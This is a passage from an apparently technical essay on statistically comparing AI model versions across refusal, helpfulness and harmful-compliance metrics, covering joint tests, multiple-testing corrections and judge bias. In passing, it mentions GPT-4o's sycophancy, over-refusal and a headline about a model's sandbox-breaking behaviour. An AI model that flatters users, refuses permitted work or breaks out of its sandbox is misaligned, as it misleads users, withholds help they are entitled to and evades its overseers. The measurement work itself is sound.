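3. A one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores, checks the difference. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then limits the false discovery rate to 5% across all the proposed differences.

The test needs new prompts for the same reason that the best weights for a composite need fresh data. Even then, the method can propose only differences that appear in the answers the language model is given. It could miss a rare failure, or one that the language model doesn't flag as notable, which might include flattery.

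The table shows how each approach handles the six kinds of change. "Whole-output test" means a comparison of all the models' answers, assuming enough data and a kernel sensitive to the difference.

| Change | Corrected separate tests | T² | Equal-weight sum | Whole-output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small shifts | Weak | Strong if errors are uncorrelated, weak for a uniform shift in highly correlated metrics | Best if all shifts have the same direction | May detect it |
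| Movement against the usual pattern | Miss it without an adjusted metric | Best if the metrics share prompts | Misses it when the changes cancel | May detect it |
| A trade between two behaviours | Detect it and show each direction | Detects it without a direction | Misses it | May detect it |
| One severe regression | Usually best | Loses power with each unrelated metric | Weak | Weak if most answers stay the same |
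| Changed dependence | Miss it without a combined metric | Misses it without a combined metric | Misses it | Can detect it if it compares combinations |
| An unmeasured behaviour | Miss it unless it affects a measured metric | Misses it unless it affects a measured metric | Misses it unless it affects a measured metric | Can show that something changed, but not what |

### AgentAssay's detection rate

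Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, reports what looks like a major success for joint testing. The software checks whether an AI agent has become worse after an update. It turns the record of each run into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers describing features such as the tools used, number of steps, output length and cost. It then uses Hotelling's T² to compare the fingerprints from two sets of runs.

The main experiment covered four models and three kinds of task: online shopping, customer support and coding. It included 250 checks with each approach, 25 for each of ten combinations of model and task. T² reported a difference in 86% of its checks, using about 20 runs per check. Tests of the pass rate, the share of tasks that the agent completed acceptably, never reported a difference, even with 100 runs per check.

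But every pass rate stayed at 100%, so the pass-rate tests were right to find no change. Bhardwaj also did not inject any regressions, and the description of the experiment names no other change for T² to detect. If the two sets of runs came from the same unchanged agent, a valid test at the 5% level would report a difference in about 12 or 13 of the 250 checks. The 86% rate would then be a false-alarm rate far above the intended 5%. If the agents' behaviour really had changed, the same figure could reflect high power. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Bhardwaj says tests with induced regressions are still in preparation.

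The reported figures are also inconsistent. For the same approach, the results table gives a power of 0.86, while the text and a chart give 0.79. For the complete system, the table gives 0.94 and the text gives 0.98. The complete system used no new runs, but according to one of the paper's own theorems, testing a new version requires runs of that version. What the system detected in the stored records therefore can't have been a regression in the new version.

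Bhardwaj argues that the T² fingerprint test is "strictly more powerful" than a pass-rate test for detecting behavioural regressions. This is true when an agent's behaviour changes but its pass rate does not, because a pass-rate test then has nothing to detect. It isn't true in general, because the proof treats the pass rate as part of the fingerprint, while the formal definition of the fingerprint does not include it. Under that definition, the T² test would miss a fall in the pass rate that left the fingerprint's features unchanged.

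Adding the pass rate would not make the claim true. Suppose one of 14 uncorrelated features changes, and a test of that feature alone would detect the change 80% of the time. In a large sample, T² on all 14 features detects the change only about 37% of the time, and separate tests with a Bonferroni correction detect it about 45% of the time.

AgentAssay reduces this loss by projecting the fingerprints onto a few directions that together account for at least 95% of their variance. Using fewer dimensions lowers the cut-off. But the projection discards the directions in which the features vary least, which are the ones where T² is most sensitive. The unusual change in case B was along one of these directions.

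Like Yıldız and Alpaydın's experiments with classification algorithms, this comparison is weak because it compares a joint test on many features with a test on one score. Corrected separate tests on the same 14 features might have flagged as many differences, and they would have shown whether the agent had become slower, more expensive or more prone to errors.

### Experiments with planted changes

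To measure both power and false alarms, researchers have to run the tests on models changed by a known amount and on unchanged models. No study from 2026 appears to have done this to compare a joint test with corrected separate tests of AI behaviours. Richter and colleagues altered language models on purpose, as did Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, but both groups were evaluating other methods.

The nearest equivalent is a simulation with census records. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated a system that compares each day's data with a fixed reference set. The records had 14 features, including age, and Singh gradually raised the ages by up to 20 years over ten days. At the largest shift, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the separate features detected the change on 90% of the days during the drift period. Maximum mean discrepancy, applied to all features together, never detected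 it.

This pattern is expected when one feature changes sharply and the others stay the same, but the set-up may account for much of the gap. Singh used the default kernel and warns that it can miss simple, localised changes. The list of preprocessing steps also doesn't mention rescaling. Without it, features with large numerical values, such as capital gains in dollars, could dominate the distances between records, so that a 20-year difference in age would have little effect.

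With 14 independent features and no correction, at least one test should give a false alarm on about half of the days. Singh reports only about 0.2 false-alarm days in 30 for the supposedly uncorrected tests, and exactly the same numbers after a Bonferroni correction, although Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms. The software may already have corrected the "uncorrected" tests. If so, the 90% detection rate belongs to corrected separate tests, which makes the comparison with a joint test more relevant than it first appears.

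A similar experiment with language models would need fairly few resources. Researchers could collect two sets of answers from one unchanged model, run every test on them, and count the false alarms. They could then replace a known share of one set with refusals, or with answers that are both helpful and unsafe, and count how often each test detects the change.

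## Whether the stated error rates hold on real evaluation data

A test at the 5% level has a 5% false-positive rate only if its assumptions hold, and evaluation data often violate them. An evaluator may have too few prompts, count failures that almost never happen, reuse the same few scenarios or rely on a biased judge. These problems also affect separate tests, but joint tests are often more vulnerable because small errors in many metrics add up in T².

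### Estimating the covariance from few prompts

Computing T² for ten metrics requires estimating the 55 distinct entries of the covariance matrix $S$. The large-sample cut-off of 18.3 assumes these estimates are exact, while the F cut-off for normally distributed differences accounts for their errors.

| Prompts | Correct 5% cut-off for ten metrics | False-positive rate if the evaluator uses 18.3 |
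|---|---|---|
| 25 | 41 | 39% |
| 50 | 25 | 18% |
| 100 | 21 | 10% |
| 400 | 19 | 6% |

Inverting $S$ causes the problem. Suppose the ten metrics are uncorrelated and each has a true variance of 1. Any weighted sum of them whose squared weights add up to 1 then also has a true variance of 1. In a sample of 25 prompts, however, the estimated variances of such sums typically range from about 0.2 to 2.3. T² divides by these estimates, so it gives several times too much weight to a trivial difference in the sum with the smallest estimated variance.

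The correct cut-off restores the 5% error rate but lowers the power. With 25 prompts, T² has only a 53% chance of detecting a change that it would detect 80% of the time if the covariance were known. With ten prompts or fewer, $S$ has no inverse, so T² cannot be computed.

One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the extreme variances towards the middle before $S$ is inverted. The simplest version replaces $S$ with $aS + bI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers. Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ in High Dimensions*, adjust each variance by a more flexible formula and report up to 50% more power than leading competitors at a very strict significance level. They mainly study whether a single new observation fits a reference data set, but expect their results to extend to comparing two samples.

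Shrinkage makes T² less sensitive to unusual combinations. It is unnecessary with two metrics and 400 prompts, but case B shows how much sensitivity it can remove. If shrinkage halved the correlation from −0.8 to −0.4, T² would fall from 14.4 to 4.8. Even if the evaluator recalculated the cut-off for the new statistic, the p-value would rise from 0.0007 to about 0.06.

Ignoring the correlations altogether can be worse. *An Improvement on the Hotelling $T^2$ Test* (2022) compared several methods in simulations with many variables. When the variances in different directions were similar, plain T² did worse than all the other methods. When the largest variance was roughly 100 times the smallest, shrinkage still beat plain T², but two tests that leave out the inverse covariance did no better than chance.

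An evaluator can also reduce the metrics to a few principal components, the weighted sums that vary most from prompt to prompt, much as AgentAssay does. With 25 prompts and three components fixed in advance, the cut-off falls from 41 to about 10, but the test can then miss changes like the one in case B.

Both remedies alter the distribution that T² follows when no behaviour has changed, so the usual tables no longer apply. Label-swapping, as in the max-T test, works without the tables if the evaluator repeats the shrinkage or the choice of components for every relabelled data set. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) uses permutation tests of this kind and attributes the power of the best tests to the regularised covariance rather than to the statistic.

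### Rare events

Suppose the old model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts and the new model gives two. The usual $z$ statistic is 1.4, with a p-value of 0.16, while an exact test on only the prompts where the models differ gives a p-value of 0.5. If the new model gave five harmful answers, the normal approximation would give 0.025 and the exact test 0.063, so only the first would be significant at the 5% level. If the update fixed no old failures, a two-sided exact test is significant at that level only when there are at least six new failures, or nine after a Bonferroni correction for ten metrics.

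Confidence intervals have the same problem. For two harmful answers in 1,000, the textbook interval runs from −0.08% to 0.48%, although a rate cannot be negative. If the true rate is 0.2%, about one sample in seven contains no harmful answers, and the textbook interval then has no width and misses the true rate. The Wilson interval, which stays within the possible range, runs from 0.05% to 0.73% for two harmful answers in 1,000.

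The bootstrap is also unreliable in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* presents evalstats, a software package by Ian Arawjo that chooses its methods based on simulations, mostly with 15 to 100 items. For differences between two pass rates on the same items, ordinary bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time, and 89% with 100 items. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction and contained the true difference 98% of the time. For the five new harmful answers, this interval runs from −0.02 to 1.02 percentage points. It includes zero, so the evidence falls just short of significance, as it does with the exact test.

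Rare events also make the covariance estimate in a joint test unreliable. If neither model gives a harmful answer, the harmful-compliance metric has no variance and $S$ has no inverse. $S$ also has no inverse if the evaluator adds a severity score and both harmful answers get the same severity, because one metric is then a multiple of the other. Even when $S$ has an inverse, the estimated correlations between harmful compliance and the other metrics depend almost entirely on two prompts. Leaving such a metric out of T² and testing it separately with an exact test is safer.

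### Prompts that come in clusters

Many prompt sets contain groups of similar items, such as translations or rewordings of one request. If a new model refuses one wording of a question about medication, it will probably refuse the others too, so ten wordings provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts. For clusters of $c$ prompts whose paired differences correlate at $r$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

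$$1 + (c-1)r .$$

Suppose the 400 prompts in case A are really 40 scenarios, each worded in ten ways, with a correlation of 0.2 within scenarios. The variance is then 2.8 times what it would be if the prompts were independent, so the standard error grows by 67% and $z$ falls from 2.3 to 1.4.

If the evaluator ignores the clusters, a single test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of 24%. With ten uncorrelated metrics that are all clustered in this way, at least one Bonferroni-corrected test gives a false positive 62% of the time, and the joint T² test does so 77% of the time. The joint test's rate is higher because it sums the inflated evidence from all ten metrics.

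Mandujano Reyes simulated one model's scores on 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions. On average, the correct standard error was 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one, depending on the strength of the clustering. Miller had found ratios of up to three in real benchmarks. These ratios are for a single model's score, and the ratio for a paired comparison of two models is often smaller because pairing removes the cluster effects they share.

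The simplest correction averages the differences within each cluster and treats the clusters as the sample. Label-swapping also works if the evaluator swaps whole clusters. But 400 prompts in 40 clusters then count as only 40 observations, and the cut-off for a ten-metric T² rises from 19 to 28.

A mixed model estimates the variation between clusters and between questions separately, and can handle clusters of unequal size. But Mandujano Reyes found that when the clustering was weak, the model sometimes estimated both kinds of variation as zero, so the analysis treated the questions as independent without warning. Evaluators also need to know which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes grouping them by their embeddings, numerical representations in which similar texts are close together.

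### Training runs

For a claim about a training method, the sampling unit is the training run, and evaluators rarely have many runs.

A T² test on ten metrics cannot be computed from five runs of the old recipe and five of the new, however many prompts each model answers. Once the evaluator has estimated an average for each recipe, the ten runs provide only eight independent pieces of information about the covariance, which is too few for ten metrics. With six runs of each recipe, the test can be computed, but its 5% cut-off is about 24,000. With 20 runs of each, the cut-off is a more usable 28.5.

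Separate tests are not always possible either. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so a two-sided relabelling test cannot give a p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008. At the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction for ten metrics requires a p-value below 0.005, so no metric can be significant. The max-T test still works because it compares only the largest statistic with the 252 relabelled maxima. An ordinary t test on one composite score also works if the score is fixed in advance and the runs' scores are roughly normal. Five runs of each recipe can therefore support a claim about a method, but only if the effect is large compared with the variation between runs.

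### When one judge scores several behaviours

More data reduces random error, but it makes a biased judge more misleading. Suppose a language model judges both helpfulness and refusal, and the update makes the new model's answers more polite without changing their content. The judge might misclassify polite caveats as refusals and rate polite answers as more helpful. Both metrics then rise together, as in case B, although neither behaviour has changed.

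If the judge's bias is a vector $\mathbf b$, it adds about $n\,\mathbf b'S^{-1}\mathbf b$ to T², an amount that grows with the number of prompts. With 400 prompts, a bias half the size of the changes in case B gives each metric an expected $z$ of only 0.6. At least one of two Bonferroni-corrected tests then gives a false positive about 10% of the time, but the joint test does so 38% of the time.

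Arawjo's simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* show that a judge's close agreement with humans, which researchers often report in its defence, is weak protection against false positives. For ratings from 1 to 5, the false-positive risk for most measures of agreement was highest at 0.80 to 0.90, a range conventionally called "almost perfect", and returned to normal only above 0.99. For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be 37% at an agreement of 0.81.

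The peak occurs at high agreement because random errors by the judge, which lower its agreement with humans, also widen the standard error and make the judge's bias harder to detect. For example, suppose two models are equally good, but a judge rates the new one 0.1 points too high. The true differences between their paired answers to 400 prompts have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the judge's random errors | Correlation with the true differences | False-positive rate |
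|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.45 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 48% |

The second judge is much better at rating individual answers. It has the same bias as the first, but that bias is easier to distinguish from the noise.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Humans label a random subset of the prompts, and the judge scores all of them. The corrected difference between the models is

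$$\hat d = \bar d^{\,H}_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\left(\bar d^{\,J}_{\text{unlab}} - \bar d^{\,J}_{\text{lab}}\right),$$

where $H$ stands for human scores, $J$ for the judge's scores, and the weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the judge finds a helpfulness gain of 0.12 on 50 labelled prompts, where humans find only 0.02, and a gain of 0.10 on the other 950. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected gain is 0.02 + 0.10 − 0.12, or zero.

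The method also widens the standard error, because 50 labels give only a rough estimate of the bias. Subtracting the bias and then treating all 1,000 scores as correct would leave the interval too narrow.

Arawjo built PPI versions of nine standard tests and checked them in simulations that combined several kinds of judge bias. The average false-positive rate was between 4.4% and 5.3% for all nine tests, compared with 15% to 17% for the standard versions on raw scores. With scores from real judges, the uncorrected rates were 57% to 97%, but this experiment gave each group of answers a different judge. The uncorrected rates would probably be lower if one judge scored both models.

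A more realistic demonstration used 860 essays by English learners on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference between the topics ($p = 0.47$). The average score from six language models showed a clear difference ($p = 0.0002$), even though it agreed substantially with the raters on a random sample of 30 essays per topic. After a PPI correction based on that sample, the p-value was 0.31. Repeating the correction with 300 random samples gave a significant result 15 times (5%).

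The human labels largely determine how much power remains. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's and the humans' scores, the effective number of human labels is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)} .$$

Arawjo recommends aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4. At 0.4, with 50 labels and 1,000 prompts, the effective sample size is about 81. For a paired test, $\rho$ must be the correlation for the differences between the two models' scores, which are usually harder to judge than the scores themselves.

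The labelled prompts must also be a random sample, separate from any that the evaluator used to improve the judge. When simulated evaluators did not choose at random which items to label, the paired t test's false-positive rate stayed near 5% on average but reached 22% in the worst case. For the Friedman test, which compares several models by their ranks, the worst-case rate was 59%.

None of these tests covers several metrics jointly. Those for three or more groups compare models or conditions on a single metric. The package can analyse a second metric, such as cost, alongside the first to show which models offer the best trade-offs, but Arawjo leaves other multi-metric analysis to future work.

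The PPI formula can handle several averages at once, so a corrected T² is possible in principle. However, much of the covariance estimate would have to come from the labelled prompts. With 30 labelled prompts, the number Arawjo recommends, even an ordinary ten-metric T² has a cut-off of 34. Human raters would also have to score every metric on the same prompts.

### Eleven ways to handle multiple tests

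Arawjo also compared eleven strategies for testing many pairs of models, including no correction, in simulations with 3 to 20 models and 15 to 1,000 items. Power here means the chance of showing that the best model differs from every other model. The table gives averages for six of the strategies.

| Correction | False-positive rate, yes/no scores | Power, yes/no scores | False-positive rate, 1–5 ratings | Power, 1–5 ratings |
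|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 2.9% | 39.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 2.9% | 40.5% |
| Max-T | 3.5% | 21.9% | 4.3% | 39.5% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.8% | 40.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.2% | 44.4% |

Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using the logical links between pairs. For example, if A differs from B, then C cannot equal both. Romano–Wolf is a step-by-step version of max-T, and Westfall–Young is a related method based on permutations.

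Max-T's false-positive rate was closer to the intended 5% than Holm's, but the two methods had nearly identical power. Max-T's advantage may be larger for several metrics than for several models. It was less reliable in very small samples. On real yes-or-no data with ten items, its false-positive rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.4% for Holm.

The false-positive rates in the table, where Benjamini–Hochberg looks best, seem to come from simulations in which all the models were equal. Controlling the false discovery rate also controls the family-wise error rate in that case, but not necessarily once some models differ. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for smaller samples or very rare outcomes.

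### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing which changes are plausible before the evaluator sees the data, and updates it to a posterior. A hierarchical model can learn part of the prior from related data. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) analysed two classifiers' results on many data sets together, which gave more accurate estimates than averaging the results for each data set separately. *LearnLM* (2024) used hierarchical regressions to evaluate Google's tutoring model, so that repeated ratings from the same person would not count as independent evidence.

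The same approach can estimate correlated behaviours together. If $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the list of true changes and the prior is a normal distribution with mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance $\Omega$, the posterior mean is

$$\boldsymbol\mu + \Omega\left(\Omega + S/n\right)^{-1}(\bar{\mathbf d}-\boldsymbol\mu).$$

The sampling covariance $S/n$ describes how the errors move together, and $\Omega$ describes how real changes move together. A developer could estimate $\Omega$ from earlier updates. The result is a probability for each behaviour, such as a 94% chance that refusals rose, which is easier to use than a significant T². With few prompts, a prior on $S$ can also stabilise the covariance, much as shrinkage does.

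Some Bayesian evaluations do not use this information. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives every prompt an independent prior, so the results for one prompt do not affect the estimate for another. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) declares a difference between models only when their 95% intervals do not overlap. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, this rule requires a $z$ of about 2.8, which cuts the false-positive rate to 0.6% but misses many real differences.

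*BayesJudge* (2026) offers an alternative to PPI by modelling how human raters and language-model judges make mistakes, including a judge's preference for whichever answer it sees first. It assumes that a human rater's error rates depend only on the correct verdict, not on the particular texts. PPI requires only a random sample with good human labels, not a model of the errors.

The main objection to Bayesian methods is that their error rates depend on the prior. In case B, three reasonable priors give different probabilities that refusals rose. Under the last two priors, a typical true change is as large as the standard error.

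| Prior on the two changes | Probability that refusals rose |
|---|---|
| Every size equally plausible | 88% |
| Small and independent | 94% |
| Small, with a correlation of −0.8 | 80% |

The effect on false positives can be much larger. Suppose an evaluator claims a change in one metric whenever the posterior probability of a rise, or of a fall, is above 97.5%. If the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of one standard error, the evaluator will falsely claim a change in an unchanged metric 0.6% of the time. If experience with earlier updates leads the evaluator to move the centre to a rise of two standard errors, the rate is 22%.

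Bayesians can reply that an evaluator seldom needs a guarantee for the one case where nothing changed. If the prior matches the real range of updates, claims given a probability of 94% will be right 94% of the time in the long run. But a developer that changes its training method may no longer know what range to expect. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) advises researchers to state their priors and, in most cases, to justify them.

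Evaluators can also measure error rates by simulation. In Arawjo's tests, a Bayesian test for paired yes-or-no scores had an average false-positive rate of 4.2%, but the rate rose to 9.4% with 100 items. For differences between 1–5 ratings, a Bayesian interval performed best of all the methods and contained the true difference 95.2% of the time.

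## Designing and reporting an evaluation suite

Before collecting any answers, an evaluator should write down which claims the comparison has to support, because different claims need different tests. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is the version for general use, with classifiers that block risky cybersecurity and biology requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports two claims by Anthropic, that it recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and that the safeguards are as robust as before.

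An ordinary one-sided test can support the first claim, that a metric improved. Both versions should preferably be tested on the same requests, since the number of blocks in everyday use also depends on what users ask. The second claim, that a guardrail did not worsen, requires a non-inferiority test with a stated margin, not just a non-significant difference. This test could use, for example, the share of attacks that get past the classifiers.

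### Matching tests to claims

| Claim | Test | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Something in this set changed | Joint test | None |
| This named metric improved | One separate test | None |
| At least one of these metrics improved | Separate tests | Holm or max-T |
| No guardrail worsened by more than its margin | Non-inferiority test on each guardrail | None for false positives, but each test needs more power |
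| No metric changed by more than its margin | Equivalence test on each metric | None for false positives, but each test needs more power |
| The model improved overall | Test of a composite score | None if the weights are fixed in advance |

The third row needs a correction because each metric adds a chance of a false claim. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated product changes that had no effect. With five independent success metrics and five guardrails that correlated at 0.99, 11.3% of these changes passed the uncorrected version of Spotify's shipping rule, and 4.5% passed the corrected version. (The paper's description of this setting swaps the two groups of metrics, but its figures fit only this reading.) When the guardrails were independent too, 4.7% passed the uncorrected version. This rate was low because the guardrail tests had so little power that only a third of the harmless changes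 passed all five.

People often want to claim that nothing changed, but this is the hardest claim to support. A non-significant joint test is not enough. In case A, T² had a p-value of 0.053 although the new model refused more and helped less. An equivalence test requires the 90% interval for the change to lie within the margin on both sides. In case A, the interval for refusals runs from 1.1 to 6.9 percentage points, so refusals fail the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points.

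Technology companies use the term "overall evaluation criterion" for the last row. Schultzberg and colleagues write that agreeing on one generally takes long research, and that experimenters can find a complicated formula hard to interpret.

### Keeping one row per answer

The evaluator should score as many metrics as possible on the same answers. The evaluator can then estimate the sampling correlation and count combinations, such as answers that are both helpful and unsafe. Over-refusal and harmful compliance still have to be measured on different prompts.

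Chandrahas's software library, evalci, uses a table with one row per answer. The columns give the item, the model and the score, with optional columns for the topic and for repeated answers to the same item. A suite that measures several behaviours also needs a column for each metric, and columns for the prompt's cluster and the training run. If a score is missing, the row should record why.

The text of every answer is also worth keeping. When someone names a new failure, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy, the evaluator can score old answers for it without rerunning the old model. But if the idea for the new metric came from those answers, the evaluator needs new prompts to test it.

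The record has to identify the system as well as the model. When Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. An evaluator who counts each block as a refusal will report more over-refusal than one who scores the answer the user receives. Testers can also switch safeguards off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that its tests of the model as an agent ran without the additional safeguards used in production, so those results describe the model and not the product.

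The choice of prompts limits what the statistics can show. Standard errors assume that prompts are drawn at random from some larger set. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items. For hand-picked prompts, a standard error measures how much results would vary across hypothetical redraws that nobody could carry out. A confidence interval is still useful as a lower bound on the uncertainty, but the evaluator should explain how the prompts were chosen.

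Bean and colleagues also recommend holding back some test items. Developers who repeatedly improve a model against the same benchmark end up fitting the model to it, even if they act in good faith. This problem is severe when the same release suite is used for every update.

### How many prompts?

The necessary number of prompts depends on the claim, the smallest change worth detecting, and, for a joint test, the correlation. Let $\delta$ be the change divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences. For one metric, 80% power at the 5% level requires

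$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\delta}\right)^2 ,$$

where 0.84 is the normal value that gives 80% power. For a joint test of two metrics in a large sample, the requirement is

$$n = \frac{9.63}{\boldsymbol\delta' R^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta},$$

where $\boldsymbol\delta$ lists the two standardised changes and $R$ is their correlation matrix. The number 9.63 is how far a real change must raise the average of T² for the test to have 80% power.

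Suppose both metrics shift by $\delta = 0.1$ standard deviations. In the running example, that is 3.5 percentage points for refusals and 0.087 points for helpfulness. If the sampling correlation is $\rho$, the denominator is $2\delta^2/(1+\rho)$ when the metrics shift in the same direction and $2\delta^2/(1-\rho)$ when they shift in opposite directions. With a correlation of −0.8, a shift in the same direction goes against the usual pattern.

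| What the evaluator wants to detect | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Joint test, shifts against the usual pattern | 97 |
| Joint test, uncorrelated metrics | 482 |
| Equal-weight sum, shifts along the usual pattern | 706 |
| One metric, no correction | 785 |
| Joint test, shifts along the usual pattern | 867 |
| One named metric, Bonferroni correction for two | 950 |

A joint test on the same two metrics needs nine times as many prompts to detect one pattern of changes as to detect the other. An evaluator who plans for 97 prompts is therefore assuming that the change will be an unusual one. If only refusals matter, a Bonferroni-corrected test with 97 prompts has about a 10% chance of detecting a 3.5-point rise.

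The figure of 97 also depends heavily on the assumed correlation. If the real correlation is −0.4, the joint test needs 289 prompts, and with 97 it has only 34% power. The evaluator can estimate the correlation in a small pilot study, and should round the result towards zero when the unusual pattern is the target. It's safer to plan for the hardest claim on the list, which in this example needs 950 prompts, more than enough for the other rows.

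These numbers apply only if the prompts are independent. With ten wordings of each scenario and a correlation of 0.2 within scenarios, the evaluator must multiply the numbers by 2.8, so 950 prompts become 2,660.

Software can miscalculate the required number of prompts if it doesn't account for pairing. Chandrahas's library has a quick formula for comparing two proportions, which treats the models' answers as independent. If the old model refuses 10% of prompts and the new one 13.5%, the formula gives a sample size of about 1,325 prompts, although a paired test needs only 785. The library also offers a simulation that accounts for shared difficulty between the two models. The simulation's correlation setting describes how two models agree on one metric, not the correlation between two metrics.

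Rare failures need a separate calculation. If a model gives no harmful answers to $n$ independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harmful-answer rate is about $3/n$. An evaluator who wants to show that the rate is below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers.

### Finding out which metric moved

A significant joint test leaves the evaluator with the question of what changed. A common habit is to test each metric at the 5% level once the joint test has rejected. This is unsafe with more than two metrics. Suppose that one of ten metrics has really changed by a large amount. The joint test then rejects almost every time, so it no longer protects the other nine metrics. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim about them is

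$$1 - 0.95^9 = 37\% .$$

The joint test limits false claims only when none of the behaviours has changed, and a significant result gives the evaluator good reason to think that at least one has.

Closed testing solves the problem by testing every non-empty subset of the metrics. Each test uses the 5% level, and its null hypothesis is that no metric in the subset changed. The evaluator may claim that a metric changed only if the tests reject the null hypothesis for every subset containing it.

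This works because a false claim about any unchanged metric would also require rejecting the joint null hypothesis for the subset of all unchanged metrics. That hypothesis is true, so the chance of rejecting it is at most 5%. This holds however many metrics changed and however the metrics correlate, provided that each joint test is valid.

With two metrics, the subsets are refusals, helpfulness, and the pair. The common practice of running a joint test followed by separate tests at 5% covers all three, so it is the same as closed testing. With ten metrics there are 1,023 subsets, but shortcuts exist for some joint tests. For example, if the evaluator tests each subset by applying Bonferroni to its smallest p-value, closed testing reduces to Holm's method.

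The evaluator's choice of joint test determines what may be claimed. In case A, both separate tests have a p-value of 0.021, so the result depends entirely on the joint test. In case B, both separate p-values are 0.23, so no joint test can justify a claim about refusals or helpfulness alone.

| Test of the pair | Case A, p-value | Claims allowed in case A | Case B, p-value | Claims allowed in case B |
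|---|---|---|---|---|
| T² | 0.053 | None | 0.0007 | The pair moved |
| Bonferroni | 0.043 | Refusals rose, helpfulness fell | 0.46 | None |
| Max-T | 0.035 | Refusals rose, helpfulness fell | 0.33 | None |
| Equal-weight sum of refusals and lost helpfulness | 0.015 | Refusals rose, helpfulness fell | 1 | None |

An evaluator who tries all four tests and reports the most convenient one loses the 5% guarantee, so the plan should specify which test to use. For two metrics where the usual pattern is the main worry, any of the last three tests is better than T². T² is the right choice only if the evaluator would find it useful to know that the pair moved.

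With more metrics, closed testing based on T² becomes a poor way to find which ones changed. Suppose ten metrics are uncorrelated and nine show exactly no change. To detect a change in the tenth, closed testing must reject every subset that contains it. The largest subset has a cut-off of 18.3, so the tenth metric needs a $z$ of $\sqrt{18.3}$, or 4.28. Holm's method requires a $z$ of only 2.81.

However, closed testing can narrow a change down to a group of metrics. Suppose the evaluator adds answer length to case B, with a $z$ of 0.3 and no correlation with the other two metrics. T² for all three is 14.5, with a p-value of 0.002, and T² for refusals and helpfulness is 14.4. Closed testing rejects every subset that contains both of these metrics, so the evaluator can claim that the change involves at least one of them, but cannot claim that it involves answer length.

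A simpler method is to rank the metrics by importance beforehand. The evaluator tests each in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first non-significant result. A false claim can occur only if the first unchanged metric in the list gives a false positive, so the chance of any false claim is at most 5%. Schultzberg and colleagues mention a similar scheme from clinical trials, in which researchers test secondary outcomes only after the primary ones. In case A, the method supports both claims without any correction. Its weakness is that one non-significant result near the top of the list ends the testing, even if harmful compliance comes next and has clearly risen.

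If the evaluator did not plan for an unusual combination, the best response to case B is to collect more data. The weights $S^{-1}\bar{\mathbf d}$ give the weighted sum that produced the large T², which here is the standardised rise in refusals plus the standardised rise in helpfulness. The evaluator can then test that sum on new prompts with the ordinary cut-off of 1.96. If the real change is as large as the first estimate, about 220 new prompts give 80% power. Using more would be prudent, because a pattern that stands out in one sample usually looks weaker in the next.

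### Three widths of interval

A p-value does not show how large a change might be, so the report should give confidence intervals. Their width depends on how many statements they must cover at once. The table uses the standard errors from case A, which are 1.75 percentage points for refusals and 0.0435 points for helpfulness.

| What the 95% covers | Standard errors on each side | Change in refusals, points | Change in helpfulness |
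|---|---|---|---|
| Each metric on its own | 1.96 | +0.6 to +7.4 | −0.185 to −0.015 |
| Both metrics together (Bonferroni) | 2.24 | +0.1 to +7.9 | −0.197 to −0.003 |
| Every weighted sum of the two (T²) | 2.45 | −0.3 to +8.3 | −0.207 to +0.007 |

The widest intervals include zero on both metrics, which is consistent with T² narrowly missing significance. They are worth using only if readers will try their own weighted sums of the metrics. With ten metrics, the three multipliers are 1.96, 2.81 and 4.28, so intervals that cover every weighted sum become very wide.

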